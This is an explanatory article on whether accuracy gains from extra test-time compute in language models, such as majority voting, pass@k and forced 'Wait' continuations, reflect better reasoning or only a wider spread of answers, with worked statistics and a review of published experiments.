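# Do accuracy gains from sampling more model outputs show a better model or only more randomness?

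## What can change when a model is sampled more

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses while answering a question, rather than during training. Increasing it often raises scores in mathematics, programming and science. A model can write out longer reasoning before it answers, or it can answer the same question many times, and a vote, a program or another model can then pick one answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, shows o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rising steadily with test-time compute.

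Such a climb in accuracy can mean that the extra computation made right answers more likely, or only that the model's answers became more varied, so that a right one turned up more often. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) argued that variety explains most of the early gain from prompting a model to keep reasoning, a popular technique. They called that gain an illusion, "driven by randomness rather than genuine policy refinement". The difference matters to anyone who will ask only once, because a single answer deserves more trust if right answers have become more likely. If the answers have only become more varied, the model does a little better on questions it used to get wrong but becomes less dependable on those it used to get right.

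### Policy, reward, temperature and entropy

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. A model's policy is its probability distribution over answers to a question under fixed sampling settings. Many current models write a reasoning trace before the final answer. Ghosal and colleagues write this as x → z → y, where the model draws a trace z given the question x, then draws an answer y given both the question and the trace. The overall probability of an answer is a sum over all the traces that could have led to it.

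The temperature setting controls how random the draws are. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Pass@k* that at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, and that raising the temperature flattens the distribution so that less likely tokens come up more often. One network run at two temperatures therefore has two policies. When testing models, Artificial Analysis uses temperature 0 for those that do not write reasoning traces and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another value (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

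The reward is the score an answer receives, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. With that scoring, the expected reward on a question is the probability that a single answer is right. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the possible answers. It is −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to question x. A model that gives four answers equally often has entropy of about 1.39 (in natural logarithms). Entropy doesn't depend on correctness, so a model that always gives the same answer has entropy 0 whether that answer is right or wrong.

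### One longer trace or many separate answers

Extra computation can go into a single line of reasoning, where later text depends on earlier text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to force this. When the model is about to produce the marker that ends its reasoning, the software suppresses the marker and appends the word "Wait", and the model continues. In the experiments, the software did this two, four or six times per question. In a coarser version, which *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats separately, the model finishes a whole solution and then writes another that builds on it.

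The alternative is to ask the model the same question many times independently and combine the answers. *Continually self-improving AI* also includes this method, with majority votes over up to 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at temperature 1.

A longer trace changes the text from which the model draws its answer, so it can also change the distribution over answers, for better or worse. Independent answers all come from the same distribution, so the sixty-fourth is no better on average than the first, and any gain must come from how the answers are used. "More randomness" can therefore mean either more draws from the same distribution or a wider distribution.

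### Three scores that people confuse

Mean accuracy, also called pass@1, is the share of questions a model answers correctly, on average, when asked each question once. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, estimates it in the usual way, by having most models attempt each question three times, calculating the share of correct attempts per question, and averaging over the questions.

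A different score is the accuracy of one answer selected from several samples. The answer can be selected by majority voting, also called self-consistency, which returns the most frequent answer. It can also be selected using a verifier, which is a program, proof checker or model that judges whether an answer is correct.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex models, point out that this equals the score of a selector that knows the hidden tests. A user with a perfect verifier can achieve that score. Without one, it is the upper limit for any method that must choose among the same k answers.

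These three numbers can differ widely, as they do for Codex-S, a version of Codex that Chen and colleagues trained further on stand-alone functions. It solved 37.7% of their 164 programming problems with a single sample. When they drew 100 samples and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. At least one of the 100 samples was right on 77.5% of the problems. OpenAI's figures for o1 on the 2024 AIME also rose with more samples, from 74% with one sample per problem to 83% with a vote among 64 and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues report in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* that GPT-4o, an older model that does not write long reasoning traces, averaged 48.1% over five runs on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. At least one of the five answers was right on 74.2% of the questions.

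In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) express the accuracy of the selected answer as coverage multiplied by conversion. Coverage is the chance that the pool of candidates contains a right answer, and conversion is the chance that the procedure picks a right answer when the pool has one. For voting, *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) expresses the loss as pass@k minus voting accuracy, which is the share of questions on which the model produced a right answer but the vote missed it.

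Developers' own documents mix these scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) uses pass@1 by default, but it reports olympiad results as averages over four or eight runs and results on one condensed-matter physics benchmark as pass@8. An average over eight runs still estimates mean accuracy, whereas pass@8 gives full credit if any of eight tries succeeds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) explicitly states that its "single attempt" settings allow no majority voting or parallel computation.

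### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers per question and record whether any is correct, but the result varies a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n (they used 200, with k up to 100), count the correct answers c, and compute for each question

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts every set of k answers that one could pick from the n. The numerator counts the sets that consist entirely of wrong answers. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random set of k contains no right answer, and one minus the fraction is the chance that it contains at least one. If fewer than k of the answers are wrong, every set contains a right one and the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average over questions.

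Chen and colleagues show that estimating the success rate as p̂ = c/n and reporting 1 − (1 − p̂)^k gives a biased estimate of pass@k. For example, suppose the true success rate is 0.3 and n = k = 2, so the true pass@2 is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Two draws contain zero, one or two right answers with probabilities 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09. The biased formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 for these outcomes, which average 0.405 when weighted by their probabilities. The estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 0, 1 and 1, which average exactly 0.51. Their general proof weights each possible count i of right answers by its binomial probability and uses the fact that C(n−i, k) · C(n, i) / C(n, k) = C(n−k, i) to reduce the sum to 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the true success rate.

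Calculating pass@k requires n independent, complete attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe coding benchmarks that instead set n to the number of unit tests for a single submission. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although neither program works. On a benchmark of simulated agents that they built to measure the effect of this mistake, it raised scores of between 0 and 0.125 to about 0.97.

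Even when calculated correctly, pass@k depends heavily on how much the sampled outputs vary. Chen and colleagues found that the same 679-million-parameter model did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses in full, which is why *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32.

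### A question answered correctly 30% of the time

For example, a model might answer a question correctly in 30% of its attempts, and we could draw more answers from it without changing its policy.

| Answers drawn | Mean accuracy | Standard error of its estimate | Chance of at least one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
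| 100 | 0.30 | 0.05 | above 0.999 |

Sampling more answers doesn't change a model's expected accuracy. It only makes the estimate more precise, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. *N-GRPO* (2026) samples 32 answers per problem for this reason, and their average is an unbiased estimate of pass@1. Google DeepMind also averages repeated trials "to reduce variance". On this question, pass@k rises from 0.30 with one draw to 0.97 with ten, although the model has not changed. A stricter score, such as the pass^5 that Artificial Analysis uses for one of its tests, falls with more attempts. It measures the chance that all five attempts succeed, which on this question would be 0.002.

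Whether majority voting gets the question right depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. As the number of draws grows, the vote settles on the most probable answer, so it is almost always right if seven wrong answers have 10% each and almost always wrong if one wrong answer has 40%. More generally, *Sequent-Prover* (2026) states that voting helps on the assumption that wrong answers are more diverse than right ones. Papers also define a correct vote differently. *Sequent-Prover* counts a vote as correct only if more than half of the answers are correct, and by that rule the 30% question scores about 0.05 with ten draws, however the wrong answers are distributed. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* requires only that the right answer be the most frequent, and gives partial credit for ties.

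### Five explanations of a gain

When a score goes up after extra computation, any of the following may be responsible, alone or together.

1. Probability has shifted towards right answers. Training provides a clear case. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model on problems with checkable answers, and its mean accuracy on the 2024 AIME went from 15.6% to 77.9%. Flattening the old distribution could not have done this. Flattening only helps right answers that are not already the top answer (the one the model gives most often), and such an answer can never hold more than half of the probability.

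2. The answers have spread more widely. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 80% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time, and a flatter distribution changes these to 59% and 21%. Mean accuracy on the question doubles while the top answer is still wrong. The same flattening would cost about 21 points on a question where the right answer had the 80%. A rise in mean accuracy therefore cannot, without further evidence, tell spread from a shift towards right answers.

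3. Selection has improved. The policy and even the sampled answers can stay exactly the same. Yang and colleagues had five models write three candidate programs for each of 100 tasks. When each model judged its own candidates, 376 of the 500 final submissions were correct, fewer than the 419 from answering once. When the researchers instead kept whichever of the same programs passed the most public example tests, 453 were correct. Selection leaves mean accuracy untouched, which makes it easier to rule out than spread.

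4. More answers are readable. Graders normally mark a missing or unreadable answer as wrong, so a model gains points whenever it finishes and states its answer in the expected form. Some of the losses from judging in the experiment by Yang and colleagues were of this kind: the judging step returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions and turned a loss of 8.6 percentage points against answering once into a gain of 3.6, with no new computation. Strictly speaking, fewer blank answers from the model itself would also be a change in the policy, but one that need not involve any better reasoning.

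5. The gain is a statistical accident. Many of these tests are small, and the AIME set that Ghosal and colleagues used has 30 problems. A model with an even chance on each of 30 problems will score anywhere between about 32% and 68% in most single runs, so a rise of several points between two runs can occur when nothing about the model, its answers or the selection has changed.

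## How a wider spread raises expected reward

Ghosal and colleagues use a simple model to show how spread alone can raise a score. Every possible answer is a point on a line. The policy is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μπ and variance σπ², the average squared distance from the mean. Most answers fall near μπ, and they scatter more widely as σπ² grows. The reward is also a bell curve, with variance σr². It peaks at the best answer, μr, and falls toward zero as answers get farther from it.

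### The peak in the Gaussian model

The expected reward is the reward at each point on the line, weighted by how likely the policy is to produce that point. Multiplying two normal densities and integrating over the line gives a third normal density, in which the variances add. If d is the distance between the two means and S = σπ² + σr², the expected reward is

E = 1/√(2πS) · exp(−d² / 2S)

where the π under the root is the number 3.14, not the policy. Widening the policy raises S and leaves d alone. The exponential then grows, because the policy reaches further towards the best answer, while the factor in front of it shrinks, because the same total probability covers more of the line. Ghosal and colleagues call these the coverage effect and the dilution effect. Taking the logarithm of E and differentiating shows which of them is larger:

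∂ log E / ∂S = d²/(2S²) − 1/(2S) = (d² − S) / (2S²)

The first term comes from coverage and the second from dilution. The slope is positive when S is below d² and negative when S is above it, so expected reward peaks at S = d², where the policy variance is d² − σr². Since S is at least σr², widening the policy can raise expected reward only if its centre is more than σr from the best answer (d > σr). Otherwise, any widening lowers the reward.

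For example, let d = 3 and σr = 1.

| Policy variance | S | Expected reward | As a share of the highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.004 | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.030 | 7% |
| 8 | 9 | 0.081 | 20% |
| 35 | 36 | 0.059 | 15% |

The most probable answer is the same in every row, and it is a bad one, three units from the best answer. If it were only 0.5 units away, raising the variance from 1 to 8 would instead lower the expected reward from 0.265 to 0.131.

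This gives a possible reason why accuracy might rise and then fall as a model reasons for longer. Ghosal and colleagues hypothesize that, in real models, prompts such as "Wait" widen the distribution over answers. As support, they report measurements in which entropy rises as reasoning gets longer. But the Gaussian model assumes a fixed mean, and a moving mean can produce the same curve. If the policy variance stays at 1 and the gap goes from 3 to 2.24 and then back to 2.51, the expected reward is again 0.030, 0.081 and 0.059. The answers get better and then worse while the spread stays the same. So a rise and fall in accuracy is compatible with a change in spread but doesn't favor that explanation over a moving mean.

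### Where bell curves fit poorly

Answers to most questions do not lie on a line where distance measures error. Two programs have no natural distance between them, and even when answers are numbers, 113 is not nearly right if the answer is 114. The reward is also not a bell curve when answers are simply right or wrong, as in the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues. In that case, σr and the gap d are undefined, and the effect of a wider spread depends on how much of the probability it moves goes to the right answer.

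A bell curve can widen without limit, so its expected reward eventually sinks towards zero, but on a question with four options, the widest possible spread is a uniform guess, which is right 25% of the time. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no formal theory of how variance and entropy affect reasoning.

### Flattening a distribution over separate answers

Part of the Gaussian model does carry over. If one raises a normal density to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescales it so that it again totals 1, the result is a normal density with the same mean and variance σ²/β. Widening the policy from a variance of 1 to 8 is therefore the same as choosing β = 1/8. The same operation works on a list of separate answers:

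p_β(y) = p(y)^β / Σ p(y′)^β

where the sum runs over all the answers. Lower values of β give a flatter distribution. Ghosal and colleagues do not make this calculation. It is worked out here from general properties of the operation, which Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, set out for classifiers.

Two of those properties make the flattened distribution a good model of added spread with no other change. First, entropy always rises as β falls, unless all the answers are already equally likely. Second, of all distributions with a given entropy, the flattened one is closest to the original by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Mattei and Loureiro give an example with probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 and a target entropy of 0.9. The closest distribution with that entropy has β of about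 0.37 and probabilities of roughly 0.12, 0.26 and 0.62.

Whether the right answer gains depends on how its probability compares with the others. The logarithm of its new share is β log p(y) − log Z(β), where Z(β) is the sum in the denominator. The slope of log Z(β) is the average log probability of the answers, weighted by their current shares. The slope of the whole expression is therefore

log p(y) − (average log probability)

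Lowering β slightly from 1 raises the right answer's probability only if its log probability is below the average, which is −H, where H is the entropy. This means the right answer's probability must be less than e^(−H). Suppose a question has four possible answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, so the threshold is 0.39. With β = 0.5, a right answer at 0.1 rises to 0.177, and a right answer at 0.7 falls to 0.469.

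A wrong top answer is necessary for a gain but does not guarantee one. If five answers have probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.31. When the right answer is the one at 0.40, its probability is above the threshold, and β = 0.5 lowers that probability to 0.32.

An answer can also gain probability at first and lose it later, because the average log probability falls as the distribution flattens. Suppose that one wrong answer has a probability of 90%, the right answer has 5%, and fifty other wrong answers have 0.1% each. The right answer's probability rises to 8.7% at β = 0.6, then falls to 5.3% at β = 0.3 and to 1.9% when all 52 answers are equally likely. Coverage and dilution therefore have counterparts even when the answers don't lie on a line and their probabilities don't follow a bell curve.

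### When flattening raises the score of a whole test

On a test where every question has answer probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, setting β = 0.5 raises accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on a question whose top answer is wrong and lowers it by 23.1 on a question whose top answer is right. The loss is three times the gain because the probability taken from the top answer is split equally among the other three. Mean accuracy therefore rises only if the top answer is wrong on more than three quarters of the questions. An answer picked at random from the four would be wrong on three quarters, so the model's top answer has to be right less often than a random guess.

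A more general result follows from a 1965 theorem that Mattei and Loureiro discuss. Flattening never increases the combined probability of the top k answers, for any k, so it only moves probability down the ranking. Among questions on which a model has the same set of probabilities, flattening cannot raise mean accuracy if higher-ranked answers are right at least as often as lower-ranked ones. A gain from spread alone therefore requires some lower-ranked answers to be right more often than higher-ranked ones, at least on questions where the model is uncertain.

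A model with high accuracy can still gain this way. Suppose a model gives the right answer with certainty on 80% of questions, so flattening has no effect there. On the rest, as in the earlier example, flattening raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 21% but leaves a wrong answer most likely. Mean accuracy then rises from 82% to about 84%. But this requires the model's probability to be spread out only on questions where its most likely answer is wrong. If it is also spread out on many questions that the model mostly gets right, the losses there soon outweigh the gains.

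Experiments that narrow the spread suggest that rankings are often informative. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) lowered the temperature of three small models to 0.25, which concentrates probability. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base rose from 39.0% to 63.1% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, but only from 28.6% to 31.4% on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA. GPQA has four options per question, so the model started barely above chance, and its ranking held too little information for a lower temperature to help much. The instruction-tuned version of the model, which started at 73.1% on MATH500, gained 2.3 points there and lost 0.8 on GPQA.

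### Two consequences that experiments can check

Flattening raises the answers' probabilities to a positive power, which keeps them in the same order, so the top answer stays the same at every value of β. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among adjustments that are linear in a classifier's raw scores or log probabilities, only flattening always preserves the top answer.

Flattening therefore never raises accuracy above 50% on a question whose top answer is wrong, because the wrong answer remains more likely than the right one. If the top answer is right on 60% of a test's questions, flattening cannot raise mean accuracy above 80%. Accuracy would approach that limit only if the model were certain of the right answer on those 60% and the right answer nearly tied with the top answer on all the others.

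Researchers can test both consequences by sampling many answers to each question before and after the extra computation. A rise in entropy does not prove that only the spread has changed. For example, the probabilities a policy gives to four answers could go from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.25, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.15. Entropy would rise from 0.94 to 1.28 nats, but the second answer would also become the most likely. If that answer is right, the model has both spread its answers and become more likely to give the correct one.

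### Temperature does not flatten final answers

For a single choice from a list, the temperature setting controls β directly, with β = 1/temperature. But a language model applies the temperature to each token separately, and Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this is not the same as raising the probabilities of complete outputs to a power. The temperature acts on a token's overall probability, which already adds together everything that might follow it, while the power operation acts on each complete output before the adding. In a two-token example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), squaring the probabilities of complete answers leaves a probability of 0.213 on those that begin with a token whose continuations are uncertain. Using a temperature of 1/2, which squares the probabilities token by token, leaves 0.308.

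Mattei and Loureiro describe a two-token model in which raising the temperature lowers the entropy over part of the temperature range. This can happen when a higher temperature makes the model more likely to choose a first token that makes the second more predictable. They leave open how much this matters for real language models.

Flattening the distribution over reasoning traces can also change which answer is most likely, because many different traces can end in the same answer. Suppose that a model writes one of three traces. One has a probability of 0.6 and leads to a wrong answer, and the other two have 0.2 each and both lead to the right answer. The wrong answer is then more likely, at 60% to 40%. Flattening with β = 0.5 changes the trace probabilities to 0.464, 0.268 and 0.268, so the right answer becomes the most likely, at 53.6%, although only the randomness with which the model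 chooses a trace has changed.

The two consequences therefore hold when the distribution over final answers flattens, but both can fail when randomness enters while the model is still writing its trace. If a top answer changes from wrong to right, we can reject the hypothesis that the final answers have merely flattened, but we can't yet conclude that the model reasoned better.

### What counts as a better policy

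In the Gaussian example, widening the policy from a variance of 1 to 8 nearly triples the expected reward. Ghosal and colleagues write that in such cases the reward rises "not because the policy has improved", and they put the word "Mirage" in the title of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Yet they also state the objective of training a reasoning model as maximising expected reward, and by that measure the wider policy is better. Calling the gain an illusion requires another criterion, which they do not define, although their remark that the added variance ends up "undermining precision" suggests that they have reliability in mind.

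One possible criterion is the order of the answers, so that a policy improves when a right answer becomes more likely than a wrong one that used to be ahead of it. Flattening the distribution over answers never does this. Order matters in practice because a majority vote over many samples returns the most likely answer, so flattening doesn't help someone who votes. But the criterion is strict, since a right answer that rises from 10% to 45% would not count as progress if a wrong one still had 46%.

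The critics have a stronger case on reliability. In the earlier example, the four answers to each question have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the top answer is wrong on 80% of the questions, setting β = 0.5 raises mean accuracy from 22.0% to 23.5%. But on the questions where the top answer is right, accuracy falls from 70% to 47%. The chance that two answers to the same question agree also falls, from 52% to 31%. A user who has learned which questions the model handles well would be worse off, despite the higher average.

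The gain also transfers badly to other questions. If the top answer is wrong on only half of them, the same flattening lowers mean accuracy from 40% to 32%. Shifting probability towards right answers, both where the top answer is right and where it is wrong, would raise the score on either test. Flattening can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the top answer is wrong, so a gain on one benchmark is a poor guide to the next.

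For some tasks, a more random policy is better in every sense that matters to the user. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which an agent guessed the label of a picture of clothing until it was right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. The standard training method produced an agent that always gave the label that seemed most likely, which is the best strategy if only one guess counts. On unfamiliar pictures, this agent kept repeating the same wrong guess. An agent that guessed at random after a first mistake did better, as did one that worked down its list of labels in order of confidence. All three performed equally well on the training pictures.

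The four-answer example shows how much the conclusion can depend on the task. Suppose now that the probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 match how often each answer is right.

| Way of guessing | Chance that the first guess is right | Average number of guesses until one is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top answer | 0.70 | No limit: it never succeeds on 30% of questions |
| Random, with the original probabilities | 0.52 | 4.0 |
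| Random, flattened with β = 0.5 | 0.38 | 3.2 |
| Top answer first, then each of the others once | 0.70 | 1.6 |

β = 0.5 is the best possible choice for a guesser with no memory of its earlier attempts. If the guesser gives an answer with probability p, it takes 1/p guesses on average to reach that answer, and the overall average is lowest when the guessing probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the true ones. The flattened policy is therefore the worst of the four for a single guess but the best memoryless policy for repeated guesses. Blind resampling with a verifier resembles repeated guessing. The benchmarks on which Ghosal and colleagues report mean accuracy resemble a single guess, and there the average score is the only reason to call extra randomness an improvement.

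The same dispute arises when a method concentrates probability instead of spreading it. Karan and Du raise the probabilities of complete outputs to a power above 1, which makes likely outputs even more likely. Their method rewrites random stretches of an output and uses the model's own probabilities to decide which versions to keep. It needs no training or verifier, and its gains on mathematics, programming and science questions come close to those of reinforcement learning and sometimes exceed them. They conclude that the untrained model is "smarter than you think". Raising the probabilities to a power leaves the order of complete outputs unchanged, as flattening does, so both would fail a criterion that requires a new ranking.

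There is still good reason to judge the two kinds of gain differently. Concentrating probability on the model's favourite answers helps when those answers tend to be right, so a gain is evidence that the model's ranking contains knowledge that ordinary sampling doesn't fully use. A gain from flattening is evidence of misplaced confidence, because flattening helps when the favourites tend to be wrong. When a gain comes only from changing the spread, the higher score is real for anyone who samples once, at that setting, from that mix of questions, but it is fair to call the gain an illusion if someone offers it as proof of better reasoning.

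Even gains from concentration can be fragile. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared concentration with training that rewards correct answers. On MATH-500, ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was right 58.3% of the time. Karan and Du's method raised this to 65.8%, and training raised it to 66.9%. On harder competition problems, with the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the method did worse than ordinary sampling, while training still produced clear gains. Mittal and colleagues also trained the smaller model to produce the outputs that were most probable under its original version. Short outputs tend to be more probable than long ones, because each additional token multiplies the output's probability by a number below 1. The model drifted towards very short responses, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 19.6%.

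## Experiments that lengthen reasoning or raise temperature

Adding "Wait" to make a model keep reasoning comes from s1, a 2025 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that accuracy rose when they did this. According to Ghosal and colleagues, such results led to a common belief that more thinking always improves accuracy. They tested this belief by adding "Wait" many more times, until the average trace in one setting was about forty times its normal length.

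### A rise followed by a fall

Ghosal and colleagues tested three small models that DeepSeek had distilled from the much larger R1 model by training them on its outputs. Two are based on Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the third on a Llama model with 8 billion. The test problems were 1,320 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, the 500 problems of MATH-500 and the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The software inserted "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop, and the only limit was the models' maximum of 32,000 tokens.

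With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. On MATH-500, the same model's accuracy rose 1.5 points from its normal 83.2%, then fell to 78.3%. Ghosal and colleagues report that accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on all three tests. In two variants, they kept adding "Wait" until the reasoning trace reached either an exact length or a minimum length, up to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy again fell at the longer lengths.

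In one example, the model correctly calculated that a man had made $70,000 by renovating a house. It gave the same answer after 5,000 tokens of thinking, but after 12,000 tokens it concluded that he had lost $10,000.

The large fall shows that forced continuation can reduce accuracy. The evidence for the early rise, which Ghosal and colleagues call an illusion, is uneven. The 5.1-point gain on GSM8K is hard to attribute to chance, because the standard error of such a difference is about 1.4 points with 1,320 problems. The 1.5-point gain on MATH-500 amounts to only seven or eight problems and could easily be chance.

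### Entropy with the trace held fixed

To support their explanation, Ghosal and colleagues measured entropy after each "Wait" by sampling several answers from the trace the model had written so far. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as average thinking grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved, then to 3.0 while accuracy fell.

These figures describe only part of the policy. The Gaussian model describes how widely answers vary across fresh attempts at a question, and each attempt produces a new trace. The entropy of the whole policy equals the average entropy with the trace fixed, plus a term for how much the answer depends on which trace the model writes, so the average fixed-trace entropy can rise while the total falls.

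Suppose a model writes one of two traces with equal probability, and one always leads to the right answer while the other always leads to the same wrong one. Entropy is 0 with the trace fixed and 0.69 for the whole policy. If further reasoning brings both traces to a point where the model gives the right answer 75% of the time and the same wrong one otherwise, both entropies become 0.56. Entropy has then risen with the trace fixed and fallen for the whole policy, while accuracy has risen from 50% to 75%. A researcher who measured entropy only with the trace fixed would see entropy and accuracy rise together, although the answers had become less varied overall.

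The MATH-500 figure also seems too high to reflect only differences between answers. With accuracy at 78.3%, wrong answers hold only 21.7% of the probability. By Fano's inequality, a standard bound, average entropy can then reach 3.0 only if a question can have at least 90,000 or so wrong answers, or about 1,300 if the unit is bits instead of natural logarithms. It seems more likely that the measurement treats different wordings of one answer as different outputs. In that case, part of the rise does not measure how many distinct answers the model gives.

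Even a perfect measurement would show only a correlation, because each "Wait" changes the length of the trace, its content and the spread of the answers at the same time. Any of these could cause the change in accuracy. The missing control is an experiment that raises entropy by the same amount without additional reasoning, for example with a higher temperature. If spread explains the early gain, accuracy on GSM8K should also rise by about five points in that experiment.

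### What a rise from 82.2% would require

The explanation can be checked against the reported scores, because flattening helps only on questions where the top answer is wrong and cannot raise accuracy on those questions above 50%. If flattening produced the whole gain of 5.1 points, the top answer must be wrong on at least 10.2% of the test questions.

Suppose the model's top answer is wrong on 20% of the questions and the model always gets the other 80% right. Its accuracy on the 20% must then rise from 11% to 36.5%. If the model sometimes errs on the other 80%, flattening lowers its accuracy there, and the overall gain becomes impossible once that accuracy falls below 96.6%. So spread can produce a gain of this size only if the model almost always gives its top answer when that answer is right.

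Another experiment by Ghosal and colleagues suggests that the 1.5-billion-parameter model does not behave that way. They recommend using the extra tokens to generate several independent traces and taking a majority vote. On GSM8K, 16,000 tokens is enough for about 40 traces of normal length. Voting across them scored 10.1 points higher than a single normal trace, while using "Wait" with the same number of tokens scored 11.8 points lower.

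A vote among that many answers usually returns the policy's top answer, so the top answer was right on roughly 92% of the questions and wrong on about 8%. Flattening the distribution could therefore add at most about 4 points. Even that gain would require the right answer to go from never appearing to nearly tying with the top answer on all of the 8%, with no losses elsewhere. Losses would be likely. A single answer was right only 82% of the time, so the model was already giving many wrong answers to questions whose top answer was right, and a flatter distribution would produce more of them.

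Ghosal and colleagues present the voting result as a remedy, but it counts against their account of the early gain. It does not refute every version of that account, because a vote among 40 answers only approximates the model's most likely answer, and the gap between 4 and 5.1 points is within sampling error. Randomness introduced while the model writes its trace can also change which answer is most likely. A direct test would also take votes among the extended traces and check whether the most likely answers had changed.

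Voting beats "Wait" by about 22 points at 16,000 tokens, but voting selects one answer from many, while the score for "Wait" is the mean accuracy of single answers. The gap therefore doesn't show that "Wait" adds mainly randomness.

### Later tests of forced continuation

The early gain does not always appear. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) tested "Wait" on two of the same distilled models and on a larger one. If a model gave a final answer before using its 32,000 tokens, they cut the answer off, appended "Wait" and let the model continue, up to 20 times. They averaged 128 answers per question, so their scores are fairly precise. One of their four tests, LiveCodeBench, consists of programming problems.

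| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Normal | 29.3% | 23.6% | 33.9% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | "Wait" | 24.6% | 19.9% | 33.4% | 17.7% |
| Qwen 7B | Normal | 54.4% | 40.5% | 50.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen 7B | "Wait" | 50.1% | 35.1% | 47.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen 14B | Normal | 68.9% | 52.8% | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 14B | "Wait" | 70.2% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 51.9% |

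The two smaller models did worse with "Wait" on every test, while the largest gained slightly on three of the four. Aghajohari and colleagues also varied the number of continuations for the smallest model on AIME 2024. Accuracy fell steadily as the average trace grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, with no initial rise. Ghosal and colleagues report a rise for the same model on the same 30 problems. Chance could produce a small rise on so few problems, and differences in the procedure may also matter. Either way, the gain that spread is supposed to explain is not dependable for these models.

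Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tried "Wait" on a newer model that had learned to stop early. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer and no reward for unfinished answers. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, training raised the model's score by 34.8 points with the 4,000-token limit. With a limit of 64,000, however, the trained model scored 30.2 points lower than the original. It used about 5,000 tokens on average, down from 27,000 before training.

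Adding "Wait" up to four times made the trained model write about 2,600 more tokens. With the 64,000-token limit, its accuracy rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench but stayed the same on AIME, where it had lost 30 points. The test was mild because it restored only a small part of the 22,000 tokens that training had removed. Zavidnyi and colleagues take the result to mean that training compressed the model's reasoning rather than merely teaching it to stop sooner.

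### When longer reasoning helps

The original Qwen3.5-4B benefits greatly from the longer reasoning it produces without prompting. It solved 0.3% of the AIME problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 78.8% with a limit of 64,000. Part of this gain comes from finishing more answers, because Zavidnyi and colleagues counted unfinished answers as wrong. Every AIME answer was unfinished at 4,000 tokens, compared with about 7% at 64,000.

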